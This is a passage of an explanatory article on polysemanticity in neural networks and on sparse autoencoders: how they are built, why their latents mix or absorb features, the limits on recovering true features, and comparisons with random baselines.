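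Training may then make use of the accidental sharing. Gould and Vrba describe a common account of how birds evolved, in which feathers first provided insulation, larger feathers on the arms then helped catch insects, and changes to the skeleton and nervous system later made flight possible. Those later changes are adaptations for flight, though the original feathers are not. In the same way, the weights that read a shared neuron's output can be adaptations even if the sharing is not.

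Suppose two features share a neuron, and we move one of them, the airplane feature, to a spare neuron without changing the later weights. The loss will probably rise, because those weights still read the airplane signal from the old neuron. The rise shows that the network now depends on the arrangement. We have to let the later layers adjust to find out whether sharing has any lasting advantage, and look at the training run to find out how it arose.

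### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Mixing could lower the loss in ways other than saving space. Neuroscientists have proposed another benefit for mixed selectivity, their term for neurons responding to combinations of variables. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analyzed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task and found that nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions the population's activity occupies, which makes the activity easier to classify with a linear readout.

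For example, suppose features a and b can each be present or absent. Neuron 1 has activation 1 when a is present and 0 otherwise, and neuron 2 does the same for b. The four possible inputs then form the corners of a square. There are 16 ways to label the corners "yes" or "no", and a linear readout can produce 14 of them. It can't output "yes" only when exactly one feature is present, because no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

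Adding a third neuron that responds to a + b doesn't help, because the four points still lie in a plane. But if it responds only when both features are present, the points become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which don't lie in a plane. A linear readout can then produce all 16 labelings of these points. For example, h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. More generally, the number of possible classifications grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains.

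The example uses three dimensions to represent two features, which is almost the opposite of saving space. One could also count "both present" as a feature, in which case neuron 3 isn't polysemantic.

The recordings support the idea that mixing raises the dimension of the activity, but this support depends partly on a statistical step. According to Shi and colleagues, Rigotti and colleagues had to enlarge the population by resampling the recorded neurons before the activity reached the maximum dimension they could estimate. A simulated population with the same amount of noise, in which each neuron responded to only one variable, stayed below that maximum.

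Mixing may also make a code more reliable. Johnston (2020) found that populations with nonlinear mixed selectivity produced far fewer decoding errors than populations without it, even when both used the same number of spikes. A brain or network could therefore benefit from mixed neurons even if it had neurons to spare.

Orhan and Ma (2015) reached a less favourable conclusion by asking how accurately one can recover the original stimuli from neurons' responses. In their model, neurons average their responses to two stimuli. In their numerical comparisons, this mixing reduced accuracy more than halving the strength of the responses or doubling the variability of spike counts relative to the mean.

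A simple linear case shows where such a loss can come from. Suppose one neuron receives 0.75x + 0.25y, another receives 0.25x + 0.75y, and both have independent noise with variance σ². To recover x without bias, we multiply the first activation by 1.5 and subtract half the second. The variance of the error is then (1.5² + 0.5²)σ² = 2.5σ², compared with σ² if each neuron had responded to one stimulus. The averaging weakens the difference between the two signals, and restoring that difference amplifies the noise. A rotation, which allows negative weights, would not amplify the noise.

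The two results are compatible because recovering x and y is a different task from classifying their combinations. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that require some function of the stimuli. Their results also don't carry over directly to superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that Orhan and Ma consider only unbiased and linear estimators and assume that every stimulus has a value on each trial. Neither condition holds in the toy models of superposition.

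Mixed selectivity in the brain may also arise partly by chance, since models in which each neuron receives fixed random inputs produce it without any learning. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* that such models only partly explain the monkey data. They matched the pattern better by rewiring the random network with a rule inspired by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Random connections may therefore produce the first mixtures in the brain, and learning may then reshape them.

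## What each cause implies for sparse dictionary methods

To understand a network, researchers have to separate the features that share a neuron, whatever caused the sharing. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It leaves the first network unchanged and represents each of its activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

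### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the network on many inputs and record the activation vector h of one layer each time. The SAE's encoder turns h into one number for each of its units, which are called latents:

z = ReLU(Uh + b).

Each row of U is the pattern that one latent responds to, and the bias b sets how well h must match the pattern before the latent becomes active. The decoder then tries to rebuild h:

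ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c.

Each latent has a direction d of length 1, and these directions form the dictionary. The vector c is a constant offset. Training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The L1 penalty in the second term keeps most latents at zero for any given input, but it also makes the active ones too small. If a feature has strength x and a latent with exactly its direction has activation z, the loss is (x − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = x − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is reconstructed as 0.9. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest encoder outputs for each input and setting the rest to zero.

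The design takes its main premise from superposition theory, which holds that h is a sum of features with fixed directions, that there may be many more features than neurons, and that only a few features are present at a time. If this holds, the dictionary should approach the feature directions and the latents the feature strengths. Older methods such as principal component analysis can't find more directions than the layer has neurons, while SAEs often have 16 to 64 times as many latents as neurons.

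An SAE returns a reconstruction even when its premise is wrong. Shi and colleagues give the example of days of the week, which some language models represent on a circle in a plane, so no single direction represents them. Researchers also choose the number of latents. According to the release notes for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

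### Four arrangements of shared features

If a layer packs the features dog, car and tree into a plane at 120° to one another, a sparse dictionary needs three latents to represent them. Latents can't be negative, so two would reach only the activations in the wedge between their directions. Three latents along the feature directions work because the encoder's ReLU removes the negative interference when a feature appears alone. In general, n packed features need n latents, which is more than the number of neurons, m.

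Perpendicular features that are rotated away from the neuron axes need no extra latents. Suppose dog has the direction (1, 1)/√2 and car has (1, −1)/√2. Two latents along these directions recover both features, so the SAE only has to change the basis. The L1 penalty helps it find the right basis. A dog at strength 2 gives h = (1.41, 1.41), for which the penalty is 2 with a single dog latent and 2.83 with one latent for each neuron axis. But if dogs and cars always appeared together at strength 1, h would always be (1.41, 0). The penalty would then be 1.41 with one latent along the first neuron axis and 2 with separate dog and car latents, so the SAE would learn the mixture.

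Suppose two features lie on one neuron with opposite signs, with dog at (1, 0) and car at (−1, 0). Latents in these directions compute ReLU(h₁), which is active for a dog, and ReLU(−h₁), which is active for a car. Both recover their feature's value exactly unless a dog and a car appear together. In Lecomte and colleagues' network with 256 features and 1,024 neurons, an SAE would need only 256 latents, a quarter of the number of neurons, to separate all the features, even though about 16 neurons respond to more than one.

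The hardest case is two features that activate one neuron with the same sign. Suppose a cat and a car both give h = (1, 0), and later layers distinguish them using information about the scene that bypasses this layer. A dictionary trained on this layer alone receives the same h for both, so it must give the same output, however many latents it has. A crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that takes several layers as input, might be able to separate them.

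The outcome changes if the layer contains the context. In the earlier example, a cat at home gives (1, 0), a car in a street gives (1, 1) and an empty street gives (0, 1). The cat and car features still have the same direction, so a dictionary of feature directions would have one latent for both. But an SAE can learn a separate latent for each of the three situations. For a car in a street, the penalty is 1.41 with one latent in the direction (1, 1)/√2 and 2 with a separate latent for each neuron, so the penalty favours the three-latent solution. The cat and the car then activate different latents, but the car's latent means "car in a street" and would not activate for a car anywhere else.

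| Arrangement | Latents needed | When separation works | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed directions | More than m | The features seldom appear together | Too few neurons |
| Rotated perpendicular directions | At most m | The features often appear separately | Nothing aligns features with neurons |
| One neuron, opposite signs | Two | The features seldom appear together | Too few neurons, or a chance collision |
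| One neuron, same sign | No number is enough without context | The layer also carries the context | Too few neurons, or a chance collision |

An SAE's success depends on how the features are arranged and how often they appear together. Why they came to share neurons doesn't matter, because the SAE is trained only on activations. Two features that point in opposite directions produce the same activations whether they ended up that way by chance or because the layer was crowded, so the SAE separates them equally well in both cases. We therefore can't infer from its success which explanation is right.

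The number of features an SAE finds could be more informative. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives shares pᵢ. They then calculate an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

and divide it by m. For five equally active features in two neurons, this gives 2.5. For the network with 256 features and 1,024 neurons, it gives 0.25, which correctly shows that the layer has room to spare. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values. But it depends on the SAE finding the right features. If the SAE split each of the 256 features evenly among eight latents, F would be 2,048, and the same layer would appear to hold two features per neuron.

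### Changing the network instead

The cause does matter when researchers try to change the network so that its neurons are easier to read. For n features, widening the layer to n neurons ends sharing caused by a shortage of neurons, but *Incidental polysemanticity* points out that removing nearly every chance collision takes on the order of n² neurons. Tolerating a few collisions takes far fewer. With m neurons, the fraction of features that share a neuron by chance is about n/2m, so 50 neurons per feature bring it down to 1%. For 10,000 features, that means 500,000 neurons instead of 25 million.

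When a layer has spare neurons, changing the starting weights or the training procedure can be enough to separate the features without raising the loss, as Jermyn and colleagues did with negative starting biases. In a crowded layer, the same changes can't create more room, so the neurons can become less mixed only if the network drops features or its loss rises.

Lecomte and colleagues suggested, but did not test, a way to split a neuron that represents two features. Researchers would copy the neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, so that later layers receive the same signal as before. They would then add a little noise to the incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy takes over one of the features.

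We can estimate how well this would work in their toy model. There the incoming and outgoing weights are the same, so we divide each copy's weights by √2 instead. If the original neuron had a weight of 1 for dogs and −1 for airplanes, each copy has about 0.71 and −0.71. The winner-take-all dynamic then moves the dog feature to the copy where noise made its weight slightly larger. The same happens to the airplane feature. Features with opposite signs don't interfere in this model, so the two move independently and end up on different copies only half the time.

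Researchers could repeat the procedure for the pairs that stay together. Each pair would need two attempts on average, so separating the pairs in 16 shared neurons would take about 32. This would take much less compute than widening the whole layer from 1,024 to about 16,000 neurons, but researchers would need to know which neurons are shared. Copying every neuron once would separate only half of the pairs, the same improvement as training a layer of twice the width from the start.

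Each attempt would also take longer than the "few more steps" of training that Lecomte and colleagues had in mind. The gap between a feature's two weights grows at a rate of only about 1.4λ at first. If the noise makes the weights differ by 0.01, one copy takes about 3.4/λ to displace the other, compared with roughly 1/λ for the original training run. Features that sometimes appear together should separate more reliably, because the reconstruction error then pushes them towards different copies.

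The procedure may also help in a crowded layer, because it adds a neuron that the network can use. But a feature the network had previously dropped might take up the new space, and the copies could become mixed again. In the neuron-splitting tests described earlier, Kong and colleagues showed that adding neurons can reduce mixing and improve accuracy when neurons are scarce.

### Why latents can also be polysemantic

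An SAE is itself a neural network with a limited number of units, a sparsity pressure and random starting weights. Its latents can therefore mix features for much the same reasons as the neurons they are supposed to explain.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* shows when the best solution for an SAE is to mix features in one latent. It considers features that are either on or off and have perpendicular directions. The rate is the average number of active latents, and the distortion is the average squared reconstruction error. If every latent represents a single feature, each feature present adds 1 to the rate when the SAE has a latent for it and 1 to the distortion when it doesn't. The rate and distortion therefore add up to the average number of features present. A latent that represents two features can reduce this total.

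In the paper's smallest example, three features have to share two latents. Suppose wheels and windows each appear in 10% of photographs, both appear in 8%, and snow appears in 5%. The SAE has three main options:

| Dictionary | Distortion | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Windows and snow, with wheels dropped | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Wheels and windows, with snow dropped | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| "Wheels and windows" as one latent, and snow | 0.04 | 0.17 |

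The mixed dictionary makes an error only on the 4% of photographs that contain wheels or windows but not both. It has lower distortion than either alternative and a lower rate than the dictionary that drops snow.

According to the paper, merging wheels with windows is better than keeping windows and dropping wheels if more than half of the photographs with windows also contain wheels. Correlation doesn't determine whether two features meet this condition. Two independent features that each appear in 60% of photographs meet it with zero correlation. Two features that each appear in 1% of photographs, and together in 0.4%, don't meet it, even though their correlation is 0.39.

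SAEs tend to mix different kinds of features than the layers they describe. A crowded layer works best when the features it overlaps seldom appear together, such as cats and cars, while an SAE works best when the features it merges often appear together, such as wheels and windows. The SAE's mixed latents may be harder to notice because the features they combine are usually related.

The calculation relies on the strong assumptions that the SAE has no biases and that each latent represents a whole feature or a sum of whole features. The paper tested the general pattern by training top-k SAEs on 20 features in 6 dimensions with a penalty on mixed latents. As expected, less mixing came with more active latents or a larger error. The paper concludes that, under its assumptions, changing the training data is the only way to reduce mixing without increasing either the number of active latents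 or the error.

Adding latents does not necessarily solve the problem. Even if wheels and windows have their own latents, an additional latent for both together still helps, because it replaces two active latents with one. The wheel latent would then stay off in many photographs that contain wheels, which researchers call absorption. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption in every type of SAE except the Matryoshka SAE, which also trains smaller sections of its dictionary to rebuild the activations by themselves. On one test with the first letters of words, this reduced the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05.

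### Chance in the dictionary's own training

SAEs also start with random weights, so one latent may be the best initial match for two features. With n features and N latents, we expect about n²/2N pairs to share a best latent at the start. For 10,000 features and 320,000 latents, this is about 156 pairs. For every feature to start with its own latent, N has to be on the order of n², here about 50 million. Training can still move one feature of a pair to another latent, so these numbers describe only the starting point.

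In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), Chen, Sheen and colleagues give what they believe is the first SAE training method with a proof that it recovers the true features. Their method adjusts each latent's bias during training to keep the latent active often enough to learn but rarely enough to stay selective. The proof assumes that each activation is a sum of a few features with nonnegative strengths, and it relies on a wide dictionary for good starting directions. The proof therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary SAE with fewer latents or a different training method.

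The starting weights affect what ordinary SAEs learn. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that top-k SAEs trained from different random seeds learn noticeably different latents. Their own method gave more consistent results on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Consistency is a useful check, but it doesn't prove that the method recovered the model's real features, since two runs could make the same mistake. If merging wheels and windows into one latent lowers the training loss, every run may do so.

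### Latents that ignore word meaning

A latent that looks polysemantic may also be tracking a different feature from the one researchers had in mind. Ait Hou and Hwa checked whether SAE latents distinguish the two senses of words such as "bank". They called a latent sense-blind if its average activations for the two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. Depending on the layer, 18–32% of active latents were sense-blind in SAEs for GPT-2, and 19–36% in SAEs for Pythia-410M.

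An SAE for GPT-2 with four times as many latents had nearly the same proportion, so a shortage of latents probably isn't the cause. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that these latents represent a word's form, which is a single feature, instead of mixing two concepts. This fits many cases, but their test can't establish it, because a latent for nouns or for the start of a sentence would also respond equally to both senses of "bank". Their most striking example was a latent that was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". It was active on 47.5% of all inputs, which is too often for it to be detecting one particular word form.

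### Limits on recovering the true features

Even a dictionary with exactly the right directions can give the wrong feature strengths. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. One feature has its own axis, and the other two have opposite directions on the second axis. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first.

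In another of their examples, three features at 120° to one another have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. The SAE causes only part of this error. Equal amounts of all three features cancel, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same layer activation, and no method could recover the original values from it. A slower method that searched for the sparsest exact combination would find 0.4 and 0.2. The SAE misses these because its encoder makes only one pass through a linear map and a ReLU.

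Cui and colleagues prove that these errors vanish when features are so sparse that they almost always appear alone. This result fits the packed, rotated and opposite-sign arrangements above, where an SAE can separate features that appear alone. The proof also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, which excludes two features on one neuron with the same sign. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can meet this condition, so the result can't cover a layer that stores many features per neuron.

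They also claim that the true directions are then the only optimal solution if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. This fails in a simple case, because their analysis leaves out any sparsity pressure. Suppose two neurons hold four features along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If we rotate all four latents by 45°, they still reconstruct every activation perfectly. The first feature alone gives h = (1, 0), which the rotated dictionary represents as 0.71 of (1, 1)/√2 plus 0.71 of (1, −1)/√2. Both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error, but the rotated one has a higher L1 penalty because its total activity is 1.41 instead of 1.

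One proposed way to improve recovery when features are less sparse is to give less weight to reconstruction errors on the more polysemantic neurons. How polysemantic a neuron is is estimated from the variance of its activations. In Pythia-160M, a version of this method raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The score measures how well one language model can predict when a latent will be active, using another model's description of what activates it.

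### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores mean that an SAE has found the right features. They first generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction, with an average of 20 present at a time. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on these activations and counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent's direction.

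An SAE can rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the features behind them. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. One of them found only 3. The top-k SAE recovered 99.9% from the same kind of data, so missing information doesn't explain why the other three failed. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

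Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. In one control, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained everything else. In another, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights instead of the decoder's. Most of the tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

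| Measure | Random controls | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing a specific fact by editing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that high scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's feature directions. The gap in automated interpretability is 3 points, slightly less than the improvement Cui and colleagues reported in a different model. Small gains on such a score are therefore little evidence that an SAE has recovered more of those directions.

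The results don't show that SAEs learn nothing. A latent's interpretability depends on when it is active, which the encoder determines, so a trained encoder can pick out a meaningful pattern even if the decoder's direction is random. The cosine limit of 0.8 also allows a direction to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature direction perpendicular to its starting value. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

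Other tests show a much clearer difference between trained and random dictionaries. In one test described by Shi and colleagues, GPT-2 Small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, and researchers try to change its answer by editing a few latents. SAEs with a fixed random decoder did much worse on this test than trained ones.

They also describe SAEs for a model trained on chess games, where the position on the board provides a list of known features. The best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from their latents. SAEs for an untrained model with the same architecture scored only 0.01, so the trained model's SAEs had captured information that the model learned from the games. Linear probes, which researchers train separately for each known property of the board, scored 0.98. The SAEs therefore missed some information that linear probes could read from the activations.
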